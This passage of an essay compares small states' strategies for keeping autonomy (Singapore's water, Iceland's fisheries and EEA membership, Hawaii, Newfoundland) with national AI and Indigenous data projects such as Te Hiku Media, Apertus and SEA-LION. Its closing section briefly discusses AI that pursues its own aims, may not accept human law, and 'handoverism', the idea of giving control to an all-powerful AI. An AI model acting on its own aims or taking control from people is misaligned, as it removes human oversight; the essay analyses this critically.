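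Singapore had two long-term agreements protecting its supply of water from Johor, and Malaysia guaranteed both in the treaty that made Singapore independent. Singapore let the first, from 1961, expire in 2011, according to its National Library Board (2009). The second, from 1962, runs until 2061. It lets Singapore take 250 million gallons a day from the Johor River and requires it to offer Johor treated water equal to up to 2% of what it imports, according to *Water Agreements* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

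The price is 3 sen (hundredths of a ringgit) per thousand gallons, so the full daily amount costs 7,500 ringgit, or about $2,000. Malaysian leaders have complained about this for decades. Singapore replies that Malaysia could have reviewed the price in 1987 but didn't.

Singapore also built water sources that Malaysia couldn't turn off. It collects rain from two thirds of the island, removes salt from seawater and purifies used water into NEWater, which is clean enough to drink. In the early 2010s the head of the national water agency told Eco-Business that recycling and desalination supplied 40% of the 380 million gallons Singapore used each day, and that the country could manage without Malaysian water before 2061 "if need be" (*Singapore to meet water target before deadline*). Singapore opened its fifth desalination plant in 2022 and is expanding a planned NEWater plant (Ministry of Sustainability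 and the Environment, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Water Agreement*, 2025).

Official figures have since shown that NEWater plants have the capacity to meet up to 40% of Singapore's demand, and desalination plants about 25%, but Singapore still imports a lot of cheaper water. *Malaysia to weigh Singapore's water project plan*, from the Mexican university UDLAP's news digest Observatorio Global, puts Johor's share at roughly 40%.

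Singapore's government expects water demand in 2060 to be about double the 430 million gallons a day of the late 2010s, and plans for NEWater and desalination to be able to meet up to 85% of it, according to gov.sg's *Can the prices in the 1962 Water Agreement be revised?* If they meet 85%, reservoirs would have to provide about 129 million gallons a day once the Malaysian supply ended (15% of 860 million).

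This has been expensive. Eco-Business reported spending of S$600 million to S$800 million a year from 2006, or about S$115 to S$154 for each of the 5.2 million people then living in Singapore. Singapore would have had to spend some of that anyway, because demand was growing and the 1962 agreement caps imports.

Desalination also needs a lot of electricity, and Singapore makes nearly all of its electricity from imported gas. Replacing the whole Malaysian allowance would take around 4 million kilowatt-hours a day, at about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, or 2% to 3% of the country's electricity. Singapore has therefore swapped some of its dependence on a river for dependence on fuel. This is still an improvement by Hirschman's measure of concentration, because gas is sold by several countries rather than just Malaysia.

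It is harder to show that the plants changed Malaysia's behaviour. Malaysia never cut off the water, even when Singapore had few alternatives, and its current prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says the issue is no longer contentious. The more immediate danger is now a water shortage in Johor itself, which UDLAP's digest attributes to climate change, pollution, sand mining and demand from data centres. Singapore's plants will help with that too. A poorer country of the same size might not have been able to afford them.

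### Fish, submarines and a Russian loan

In 1952 Iceland extended the waters reserved for its own fishing boats, and British trawler owners responded by keeping Icelandic fish out of British ports. The Soviet Union offered to buy the fish, giving Iceland a second customer. This worried the United States, because Iceland was in NATO and American forces at Keflavík watched the North Atlantic for Soviet submarines.

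Iceland extended its limits three more times, reaching 200 miles in 1975, and quarrelled with Britain each time. In the last of these "Cod Wars", Icelandic ministers threatened to take the country out of NATO. Britain had about 250 times as many people, but it gave way in 1976. Thorhallsson (2018), in *A small state in world politics*, attributes all four Icelandic victories to the island's strategic importance to the United States, which also gave it generous economic aid.

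This method is risky because other countries decide how useful a small state is. After the Cold War the Americans had fewer submarines to watch, and they closed the base in 2006 over Iceland's objections. When Iceland's banks collapsed two years later, the US Federal Reserve refused the Icelandic central bank's request for the kind of emergency currency exchange that the other Nordic countries received.

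Iceland then considered a loan from Russia, which it never received. The American ambassador warned Washington and suggested that the United States might help instead, but Thorhallsson reports that officials there were relieved that Russia might pay.

A small state that deals with rival powers may also have to choose between them. In 2015 Russia restricted imports from Iceland because Iceland supported American and European sanctions over Ukraine. Russia had been buying about a tenth of Iceland's exports of fish and other marine products, and the Icelandic government considered dropping the sanctions. It kept them because Iceland depended more on the United States and Europe than on Russia.

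### European rules without a European vote

*Shelter* is economic, political or military protection that a small state obtains from a larger state or an alliance. Thorhallsson and Steinsson also count access to foreign ideas and education as shelter. Thorhallsson argues that small states need shelter before, during and after a crisis, and that they give up some of their freedom in return.

Thorhallsson and Steinsson's definition of shelter is too convenient because it includes only relationships that do a small state more good than harm. An arrangement that ruins the state can't count as a failure of shelter, because it no longer qualifies as shelter. The theory is more useful as a list of what to check before making a deal.

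Iceland's main economic shelter today is the European Economic Area (EEA), which it joined in 1994. The EEA extends most of the European Union's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, which are not EU members.

| | EEA, as now | EU membership |
|---|---|---|
| Single market | Most of it, with limits for fish and farm goods | All of it |
| New market rules | Iceland can comment on them | Iceland would have a small vote |
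| Fishing waters | Iceland decides | EU policy, apart from any exceptions Iceland negotiated |
| Trade deals with other countries | Iceland's own | The EU's |
| Currency | The króna | The króna at first, and the euro later |
| EU help in a financial crisis | No right to it | Access to EU schemes |

Iceland gets market access mainly by adopting rules that others write. Under the *Agreement on the European Economic Area*, the European Commission must consult Icelandic experts when it drafts a law, just as it consults experts from member states. Ministers and members of the European Parliament then decide without Iceland. The three non-EU countries in the agreement belong to EFTA, whose *Decision shaping* acknowledges that they have "little influence" at that stage.

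Afterwards a joint committee adds the law to the agreement. If the two sides can't agree within six months, the part of the agreement affected by the law is suspended after another six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. Iceland can therefore refuse a rule, but its companies may lose access to that part of the market. The three countries must also take a common position, so a refusal by Iceland would affect Norwegian companies too. Norway announced in 2011 that it would refuse a directive on postal services, but its next government accepted it two years later.

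The EEA Joint Committee (2026) added 245 EU legal acts to the EEA Agreement from 1 January to 18 May 2026, or nearly two a day. Many are technical, such as limits on cadmium in food, and Iceland would probably have copied some of them anyway. But a rule that suits a large country better can do serious harm to a small one. Thorhallsson notes that Iceland let money flow freely under EEA rules and failed to adopt the restrictions those rules allowed, which helped its banks grow far too big for the state to rescue.

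EEA membership didn't get Iceland a financial rescue either. The EU and the European Central Bank turned down its requests for help, and Britain and the Netherlands held up an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan while they demanded money for savers who had lost deposits in Icesave, an Icelandic online bank. The Nordic countries joined in the delay. Ireland, which was in the EU and used the euro, got help faster, but its taxpayers covered much more of their banks' losses, while Iceland left most of its banks' losses with foreign creditors. Icelanders twice voted down a deal to repay Britain and the Netherlands. In 2013 the EEA's court for the three countries ruled that Iceland had not broken the rules, so the agreement did give Iceland a place to settle the dispute where Britain's size didn't matter.

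Market access is not completely secure. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of ferroalloys, which steelmakers use, for three years. The European Commission (2025) refused to exempt Iceland and Norway because they supplied 47.4% of the imports at prices below EU producers' costs. The Norwegian government, in *The European Commission has decided to introduce safeguard measures on ferroalloys* (2025), said the EEA Agreement did not allow the EU to include them. The Commission cited an exception for serious economic difficulties. Iceland and Norway had no vote on the decision because they are not EU members.

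On 29 August 2026 Icelanders voted 52.8% to 47.2% against resuming talks on joining the EU. Opponents of the talks argued that Iceland already had access to the single market without giving up control of its fishing, according to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026). Supporters wanted lower interest rates and a more stable currency. The Brussels Times expects no new discussion of membership before 2028 (*Iceland votes against EU membership talks*, 2026).

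In *Iceland and EU Accession Referendum*, Mendez Pinedo (2026) interprets the result as support for an arrangement that works well. That seems right for the majority, and turnout was 82.6%. Icelanders kept control of the industry they cared about most and accepted foreign rules on many other things, like an Amish district that allows hired cars but not car ownership.

### How Hawaii lost its independence

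In 1875 Hawaii, then an internationally recognised kingdom, signed a treaty with the United States that let Hawaiian sugar into the American market duty-free. In return, Hawaii promised not to lease a harbour or grant special privileges to any other power. This made it harder for Hawaii to play rival powers against each other, as Iceland later did.

Hawaii's sugar exports grew from about 25 million pounds in 1875 to 260 million in 1890, nearly all of them to the United States. The planters, many of them from American families, brought in workers from China, Japan and Portugal. Native Hawaiians, whose numbers were also falling because of disease, fell from about nine tenths of the population in 1872 to less than half in 1890.

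In 1887 a group made up mostly of white businessmen and lawyers, backed by an armed militia, forced King Kalākaua to sign a new constitution. It moved most of his power to ministers he couldn't easily dismiss. It gave the vote to American and European residents who weren't citizens and denied it to Asians. Voters for the upper house also had to pass a property or income test, which most Native Hawaiians couldn't. Later that year Hawaii renewed its trade treaty with the United States and gave it exclusive use of Pearl Harbor.

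Then Congress made the treaty almost worthless. From 1891 it let in raw sugar from every country without duty and paid American growers a bounty of two cents a pound. At that rate, the bounty on Hawaii's 1890 crop would have been about $5 million, or $58 for every person in the kingdom. Congress was thinking about American consumers and growers, and it did Hawaii great harm without having to threaten it. Annexation would have made Hawaii's planters American growers too, but some opposed it because American law would have ended their contract labour system.

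In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani tried to restore the monarchy's powers and Native Hawaiians' voting rights. A committee of businessmen and lawyers overthrew her while more than 160 American sailors and marines, landed with the American minister's approval, stood nearby. President Grover Cleveland concluded that the overthrow was wrong and asked the new government to give her back the throne. It refused, and he didn't use force. In 1897 more than 21,000 people, over half of the Native Hawaiian population, signed petitions against annexation. Supporters of an annexation treaty couldn't get the two-thirds majority they needed in the Senate, so in July 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

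### How Newfoundland voted itself out

Newfoundland was a self-governing British dominion with fewer than 300,000 people, most of whom depended on fishing. It had borrowed heavily for a railway and its soldiers in the First World War. When fish prices collapsed in the Depression, interest on the debt took about 60% of the government's revenue. In April 1932 a crowd attacked the legislature in St John's, and the prime minister barely escaped.

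His successor, Frederick Alderdice, wanted to pay the creditors only part of the interest. Britain refused, fearing that a default would make other British territories look like risky borrowers. A royal commission instead proposed that Britain guarantee the debt at a lower interest rate if Newfoundland gave up its elected government until it could support itself again. The legislature agreed, and in February 1934 a governor and six appointed commissioners took over.

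Money returned to Newfoundland in the 1940s, when the Americans and Canadians built military bases there, but self-government did not. Britain held two referendums in 1948. In the first, the largest group of voters wanted their own government back, but they fell short of a majority. In the second, 52.3% chose to become a province of Canada. The voters had a real choice, and many preferred Canada's family allowances to being poor and independent again. But they chose after 14 years without an elected government, which may have weakened the habit of self-rule.

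### What separated these cases from the survivors

Iceland in 2008 had a similar population to Newfoundland in 1933, and both had a fishing industry and debts they couldn't pay. But private banks owed most of Iceland's debt, so the state could let those banks fail. Iceland could also let its currency fall, which made its exports cheaper, and borrow from the IMF, which didn't exist in 1933. The IMF imposed conditions on spending and on movements of money but didn't require Iceland to close its parliament.

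Who held power in Hawaii was a bigger problem than its income. The people who gained most from the American market took over the government, then decided who could vote. Singapore, by contrast, depended on Johor for water, but Johor's water officials couldn't vote in Singapore. A second buyer for sugar would have helped Hawaii, but by 1887 the planters would probably have handled the negotiations.

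Whether a small state was independent may have depended more on when it existed than on how cleverly it bargained. By 1900 foreign powers controlled nearly every island group in the Pacific, both those that exported sugar and those that exported very little. Even Tonga, which kept its king, had handed its foreign affairs to Britain. Nauru has about 12,000 people, no army and very little economic power, yet it has been independent since 1968.

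The biggest change was the international norm against conquest. Governments renounced war as an instrument of policy in 1928, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force against any state's territory. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half the countries that existed in 1816 no longer do, and that most of the states that disappeared died violently. After 1945 such deaths almost stopped. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months, though Kuwait's oil was surely one reason the coalition intervened.

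Law may not be the only reason conquest declined, because nuclear weapons, American power and cheaper trade arrived in the same period. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that governments mostly stopped trying to take whole countries and took small pieces of them instead, often betting that the victim wouldn't fight over so little.

The norm looks weaker in 2026 than it did for most of Iceland's history as a republic. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. President Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, an American ally. He mistakenly said "Iceland" four times while talking about Greenland, and ABC News reports that the Icelandic government then brought its referendum forward. Neither Russia nor the United States has annexed an entire recognised state, so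 the part of the norm that matters most to Iceland has survived. But the norm is less reassuring when such powerful countries treat it as optional, and both can veto any action by the UN Security Council.

Iceland has responded by adding partners. It signed a security and defence partnership with the EU in March 2026 and has recently expanded its cooperation with Germany and Finland. But its defence still depends mainly on NATO and the 1951 defence agreement with the United States, according to High North News' *EU and Iceland Strengthen Security and Defense Cooperation*. Iceland's most important protector is therefore also the country threatening its neighbour, and none of the new agreements could replace American forces in a war.

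## Building their own data, language tools and AI

Iceland depends on American companies for language technology, as well as on American troops for defense. An Icelander who dictates a message or asks a chatbot about a rental contract usually relies on a model that a foreign company trained and runs. The model can handle Icelandic because the company collected Icelandic text and speech, mostly from people who produced it for other reasons. The company sets the price, decides which questions the model will answer, and can drop Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers, if supporting it isn't worth the trouble.

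People can also come to use a language less without anyone deciding to drop it. If a voice assistant works better in English than in Māori, a bilingual family will tend to speak English to it, and the children will get less practice in Māori. A school that has planned its lessons around the assistant will find the assistant hard to replace.

One response is *data sovereignty*, a people's control over how data about them or made by them is collected, stored and used. A small Māori broadcaster has taken data sovereignty further than most governments have.

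### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media broadcasts from Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Its archive covers more than 30 years and includes around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Staff wanted searchable transcripts, but typing them by hand would have taken one person several years.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which people read short Māori phrases aloud on a website. About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours in ten days, or roughly seven minutes each. The system Te Hiku eventually built is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). If accuracy is measured by word, the system gets about one word in 12 wrong in Māori and more than one in six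 in mixed speech. That is good enough for finding a story in an archive, but a court would want a person to check the transcript.

According to Te Hiku, Lionbridge, an American company that collected language data for technology firms, offered to buy recordings for about $45 an hour. At that price, all the recordings from the competition would have sold for less than $14,000. Te Hiku refused because its leaders expected large firms to use the recordings to sell the Māori language back to Māori people as a service.

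Te Hiku Media shares its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and The Spinoff reports that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. It applies the same idea to Kaituhi, its transcription service. Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and can choose whether to let Te Hiku use it to improve the system.

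The licence binds only people who accept it in return for data or software. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. That is more than Te Hiku's archive holds, though the labels were unreliable (OpenAI found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh was English). Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to Te Hiku's evaluation of Whisper, which calls the model a case study in colonisation. Te Hiku kept its best recordings from other companies by refusing to sell them, but it couldn't stop those companies from building Māori language tools.

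Outside models have improved a lot since then. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. That isn't comparable with Te Hiku's figure, which counts words, because one wrong letter can make a whole word count as wrong. A fair test would run both systems on the same recordings, including some of elders and of people who switch to English mid-sentence. Te Hiku's lead has probably shrunk for clear, careful speech. Its archive should help most with older speakers and regional accents, which are scarce on the web.

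Te Hiku still needs outsiders. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that it built the recogniser with Nvidia's NeMo toolkit. NeMo is open-source, so Te Hiku could keep using its copy if Nvidia withdrew it. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that the New Zealand government put NZ$13 million into Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year project to help other small language communities build such tools. This funding, which averages nearly NZ$2 million a year, is a bigger worry because a later government could decide not to continue it.

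Other Māori researchers are taking a similar approach. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato has a new model that speaks Māori in the voice of a woman named Katipa. He has not released it publicly and is discussing with her three tribes how they could become its guardians. A Wellington company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which the model will need funding.

### OCAP and CARE

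First Nations in Canada began writing down their own data rules in 1998, after decades in which researchers had studied their communities and left with the results. They called the rules OCAP:

- Ownership: a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns their own personal information.
- Control: it decides how others collect, use and publish the information.
- Access: it can see data about itself wherever someone keeps them.
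- Possession: it holds the data physically, or chooses who does.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Scientists had already adopted principles for making data easy to find and reuse, and the alliance wanted them to also ask who would gain and who might be harmed.

Neither set of principles is a law. OCAP has more force in practice, mainly because of possession. A First Nation that keeps a health survey on its own server can refuse a request for the data. Canada's ethics policy for publicly funded research also requires researchers to engage with the Indigenous communities they study, and universities that ignore it can lose funding. CARE depends on universities, journals and funders choosing to apply it, and the alliance can't fine those that don't.

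Communities can sometimes use ordinary law to control how their data is used. In 1990 researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, for work on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and members of the tribe sued, saying they had never agreed to this. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the blood.

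The Havasupai knew which university had their samples, but a community may never learn that a company included its stories in trillions of words of training text. The company has also signed no agreement, and no ethics committee reviews its work. OCAP and CARE therefore work best for data that a community hasn't yet put online.

### Tribal decisions on data centres

American Indian nations have legal authority over land, which Te Hiku lacks, and several used it in 2026 to refuse data centres. On 7 March the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma's council voted 24–0 for a moratorium on developing generative AI technology and very large data centres in its territory, and barred inquiries from developers, according to Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands*. *Tribes confront growing data center development pressure* (2026) reports that the nearby Muscogee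 Nation turned down a data centre after its citizens objected. In May the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, passed a moratorium by 11–0 (McKie, 2026, *Dinilawigi approves indefinite moratorium on data centers*).

In August, after consulting its citizens for months, the Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma banned the largest data centres on land that it owns or that the United States holds in trust. In its survey, 64% of respondents opposed data centres, according to Carroll (2026), *Native American Tribe Bans Construction of Hyperscale Data Centres*. But other people own much of the reservation. According to Gizmodo's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data center projects on tribal owned lands*, the chief could only say that the nation would oppose any project there whose developers hadn't consulted it properly, and some developers were already negotiating under non-disclosure agreements.

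Federal policy encourages data centre construction. University of Oklahoma's *AI Data Centers and Tribes* (2026) identifies 12 federal laws affected by presidential initiatives on data centres, including initiatives to speed up permits and build on federal land. Not every tribe wants to refuse data centres. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) describes tribes acting as landowners, utility operators and investors as well as regulators.

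These votes mostly concern land, water and electricity. A Cherokee teenager can still use ChatGPT, and the nation would depend on the same AI companies whether their servers stood in Oklahoma or Texas. Hosting a data centre doesn't give a tribe control of the models inside it. Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the next digital divide*, see a use for AI in tribal government but warn about data privacy. If a tribe wants an AI system for its clinics, a ban on building data centres doesn't settle questions such as where patients' records go.

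### Iceland helps the American laboratories

Iceland did roughly the opposite of Te Hiku and offered its language to a large company, OpenAI. OpenAI says the country's president initiated the partnership. Around 40 volunteers then rated and corrected the Icelandic of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Icelanders care about vocabulary as well as grammar. A government department coins words from Old Norse roots so that people needn't borrow foreign ones. The Icelandic word for computer, *tölva*, means "number prophetess". A popular chatbot that used English loanwords instead could undo some of that work.

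Iceland has made helping AI developers a national project. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, proposes a guide for other small languages based on the government's experience with OpenAI. Landsbankinn's *Contribute to the digital future of Icelandic* (2025) explains that the bank gives its public texts to the national language programme, partly to record financial vocabulary. Iceland also works with Anthropic, which is giving teachers across the country access to its Claude models, according to Digital Watch's *Claude arrives in Icelandic classrooms through national teacher pilot*.

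This is a cheap way to get very capable models that can use Icelandic, but Iceland has no say over whether it keeps access to them. Foreign users of two Claude models learned in June 2026 that they had no say either. Iceland has a small hedge against losing access in TrustLLM, a European project to build a model for Germanic languages, especially those with fewer speakers. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, says that it and the University of Iceland share about a fifth of the project's €7 million. That is about €1.4 million, or €3.50 per Icelander.

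Icelanders feared that companies would leave their language out, while Te Hiku feared that companies would profit from the Māori language without answering to Māori people. Iceland's approach also depended on OpenAI being interested. A wealthy country with a president to make the introduction could get the company's attention, but speakers of hundreds of other small languages probably can't.

### Switzerland trains its own model

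In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Anyone can download it, along with the code and the means to rebuild its training data. Its developers left websites that had opted out of AI training out of that data, even where an older copy was available.

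The technical report *Apertus* (2025) says the main training run took about 6 million hours of chip time and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed $2 an hour, renting the chips would have cost about $12 million, or a little over a dollar for each Swiss resident. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the electricity bill above a million Swiss francs. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the price of the supercomputer.

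An engineer quoted in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* estimated that the model Switzerland got for that money was about two years behind the best American ones at launch. On a test of Swiss general knowledge written by Apertus's own developers, the larger version scored 67.2%, while Llama 3.3, an American model of the same size released nine months earlier, scored 74.3%. Apertus did clearly better at translating Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, for which its developers had prepared nearly 47,000 training examples covering six written varieties.

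The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents on its own systems, and a Basel news outlet uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). The digital agency Liip was less impressed when it tried Apertus in a chatbot for the city of Zurich. On Liip's main measure of answer quality, Apertus rose from 59% in October 2025 to 63% in June 2026, while GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ranged from 63% to 83% (Liip's *Apertus after 8 months*).

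Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on nearly every benchmark, and the smaller model follows instructions better than any similar model it was compared with. Liip still hasn't used Apertus for paying clients.

The project also relied on American hardware throughout. It ran on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, which SATW says Switzerland was lucky to have bought before the United States restricted their export. One fault in Nvidia's driver software made training speeds unpredictable until engineers switched off the feature responsible, and another could be fully fixed only with an update from Nvidia. Engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, the company that built the supercomputer, co-wrote *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

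### Singapore adapts other people's models

Singapore first trained small models from scratch but soon switched to adapting existing ones. The second version of its SEA-LION models is based on Meta's Llama 3, according to AI Singapore, the national programme that makes them. The developers train a finished model further on Southeast Asian languages, which costs far less than starting from scratch. One reason for the extra training is that existing models did acceptably on tests derived from English but worse on tests made for the region, as the research paper *SEA-LION* found.

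Singapore's government has budgeted S$70 million for SEA-LION and a sister model, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. That is about S$11 per resident, or roughly a tenth of what Singapore used to spend on water projects in a year. Tan, a government minister, said SEA-LION was not a frontier model. But Alibaba Cloud, which has a commercial interest in the claim, reports that a version built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked first on a Southeast Asian benchmark among open models below a certain size and runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

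Singapore gets its base models from several sources, as it does its water. SEA-LION has versions built on Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The suppliers can't take back models that Singapore has already downloaded, but if they all stopped releasing new ones, SEA-LION would slowly go out of date.

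### What "sovereign AI" is supposed to achieve

Politicians use "sovereign AI" for all these projects and for others costing billions. The phrase covers at least three goals: continuing to operate if a supplier cuts access, controlling data, and having a model that reflects local values. A project can achieve one and fail at the others.

| | Works after a cut-off | Keeps new data at home | Reflects local values |
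|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's recogniser | Yes, for speech | Yes | Through rules on who may use it and how |
| American models in Iceland | No | Depends on the contract | Better Icelandic, but the company sets the rules |
| Apertus | Yes, where it is good enough | Yes, on local computers | Partly |
| SEA-LION | Yes, where it is good enough | Yes, on local computers | Regional languages; values less clear |

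A small model can keep a service running if the service is simple enough. If every American company stopped serving Switzerland, Ticino could go on translating documents. A software firm that relies on AI agents to write its code would be in trouble, because Apertus still trails other downloadable models at tasks with several steps, according to Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes the model and uses it a lot. Switzerland would also need enough chips for everyone who wanted to switch. The supercomputing centre's own Apertus service is for its users and other Swiss academics.

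Controlling data doesn't require a national model. Ticino could have kept its documents private by running Llama or Qwen on the same computers. Apertus protects other people's data better, because its developers respected website owners' wishes about the use of their content. But building Apertus or SEA-LION doesn't remove Swiss or Malay texts from models that foreign companies have already trained.

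Values are the hardest of the three to check. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Excluding neutral answers, 97% agreed that chatbots should follow the principles. But the first principle is that chatbots should give clear, accurate and useful answers, which people in most countries would also support. The survey had no comparison group abroad, so it can't show that the charter is particularly Swiss.

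The team then used Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, to score thousands of answers against the Swiss charter. This may have worked fine, since a model can apply rules that others wrote. But any bias in how Qwen interprets neutrality could still have passed into Apertus, the Swiss model, and the developers tested the scoring mainly on answers that Qwen itself had deliberately made worse.

A model's language is easier to fix than its values. *Governments are spending billions on their own 'sovereign' AI technologies* mentions that the Swiss model Apertus writes "ss" where Germans write "ß". A model could get every such detail right and still give a Swiss teenager the same advice about her parents as an American chatbot.

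### Whether a weaker model is worth the money

The investor Nathan Benaich argues that countries become more dependent the harder they push for AI independence. His example in Fortune (2025) is the United Arab Emirates, which is spending $20 billion on a data centre project with OpenAI that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI is a Nvidia sales channel using development language* similarly argues that countries control only the final adjustments to a model and import everything the model is built on.

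This criticism fits the Emirates better than Switzerland. A company that runs a model for someone else can switch it off within hours. If Nvidia stopped selling chips to Switzerland, the ones already there would keep working for years, and so would Apertus. The Swiss would have trouble training a good successor, but they would have time to look for another supplier or negotiate.

Cost is a stronger objection. The United States Studies Centre's *Why Australia shouldn't pursue sovereign AI* warns that governments may have to support national AI developers for years, as some do with steel companies. The essay *Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks* notes that Canada has set aside CA$890 million for a single AI supercomputer, and argues that governments should instead pay for good tests of what they care about. A country that published a hard test of its language and law would give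 every AI company a target, which is close to what Iceland does. Such a test would probably do more than a national model to improve the models people actually use, but it wouldn't help if one of those companies cut the country off.

A weaker fallback can still be worth having, for the reason Hirschman gave about trade. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of benefit without access to foreign AI, and its own model could replace 60 of them. The country would then lose 40 units by refusing a supplier's demand, so it could turn down any demand that would make it lose more than that. Without the fallback, it would have reason to accept demands that led to losses of up to 100 units.

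However, the fallback has to keep up with foreign models. If they improve until the country would lose 300 without them, and the national model still makes up only 60, the country would lose 240 by refusing. It would then be in a weaker position than it was at the start, when it had no fallback. An old, unmaintained model could even do harm if a government thought the model made it safe to depend on foreign AI for more and more services.

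Most small countries could get much of this protection more cheaply by keeping several foreign open models on their own computers, adapting them as Singapore does, and regularly practising switching between them. Taiwan spent about $7.4 million on models adapted from Llama, according to Lawfare. Training from scratch makes more sense as insurance in case American and Chinese companies stop giving their models away. It also maintains a supply of people who know how to train models. But not every country needs its own model for these benefits, and Singapore has already built on Apertus.

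Commercial quality may also be the wrong standard for the smallest languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Large language models as attributes of statehood* compares national models with dictionaries, which states in Central Europe had to build from scratch. Estonia completed its etymological dictionary only in 2013, and hardly anyone would call it a waste just because English has better ones. A Romansh translator or a Māori speech recogniser can likewise be useful without matching commercial quality, though neither would do much for a hospital that relies on a frontier model for diagnosis.

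## Whether the comparison holds for advanced AI

A country that runs its own weaker model can keep a translation service going, but it still has to live beside AI systems far more capable than its people. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks some people might do this roughly as the Amish live beside modern America. On the Decoder podcast in October 2026, he said that much of humanity may choose not to live "at the technological frontier", because people get something from helping each other and having ideas of their own. Amanda Harding, who reported his remarks for The Daily Wire, also quotes him predicting that robots will build houses, grow food and do surgery unless people massively slow AI down or stop it.

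In the hopeful version, AI makes most things cheap, and each community takes what suits it and refuses the rest. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* argues for choosing technologies this way. Neal Stephenson coined "amistics" in his novel *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices cultures make about which technologies to adopt. The essay criticizes Americans for usually letting a technology spread before arguing about its ethics, without first asking how they want to live. It also questions AI companies' claims to speak for all humanity, because a universal "we" leaves little room for a particular community's standards.

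The Amish comparison is harder to sustain if, as Gates himself expects, human labour becomes unnecessary for most goods and services. The Amish can refuse so much technology partly because outsiders pay them for furniture, staircases and building work. If those customers no longer needed them, the Amish would need another way to pay for fuel, hospital bills and land.

### Who would have the leverage

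A community could depend on the firms and states that own AI, or on AI that acts for itself. An example of the first came in June 2026, when American officials cut foreigners off from two Claude models. People can lobby or sue such officials, or look for another supplier. An AI with its own aims doesn't answer to voters, and switching suppliers might not help if both suppliers' models had learned the same aims.

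Some people would welcome an AI in charge. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports this, though the figure can only be rough because that community has no clear boundary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had rejected the idea the week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but thinks that, except for not building superintelligent AI at all, the alternatives he has seen are worse or would break down.

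In an intermediate case, AI obeys its owners but they can no longer manage without its advice. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at Anthropic, discussed this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and thinks they may represent voters better at first. A minister could still reject the AI's budget, but might not know what to put in its place.

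### What earlier communities could count on

Communities that kept their own rules usually had several of the following advantages. Most of these advantages look weaker with advanced AI, especially if the AI acts for itself.

| Condition | Earlier example | If firms and states control AI | If AI acts for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance is cheap, or trade pays | The United States and the Amish | Likely for small groups | Depends on its aims and on what is scarce |
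| Courts and voters will listen | The Amish exemption from high school | Yes, while governments have reason to listen | Only if AI accepts human law |
| Change is slow enough to observe | The telephone in Lancaster County | Much less time, though a community can wait | Perhaps very little time |
| Members can judge outside advice | Farmers comparing tools | Partly, with experts and rival models | Rival models may share the same aims |
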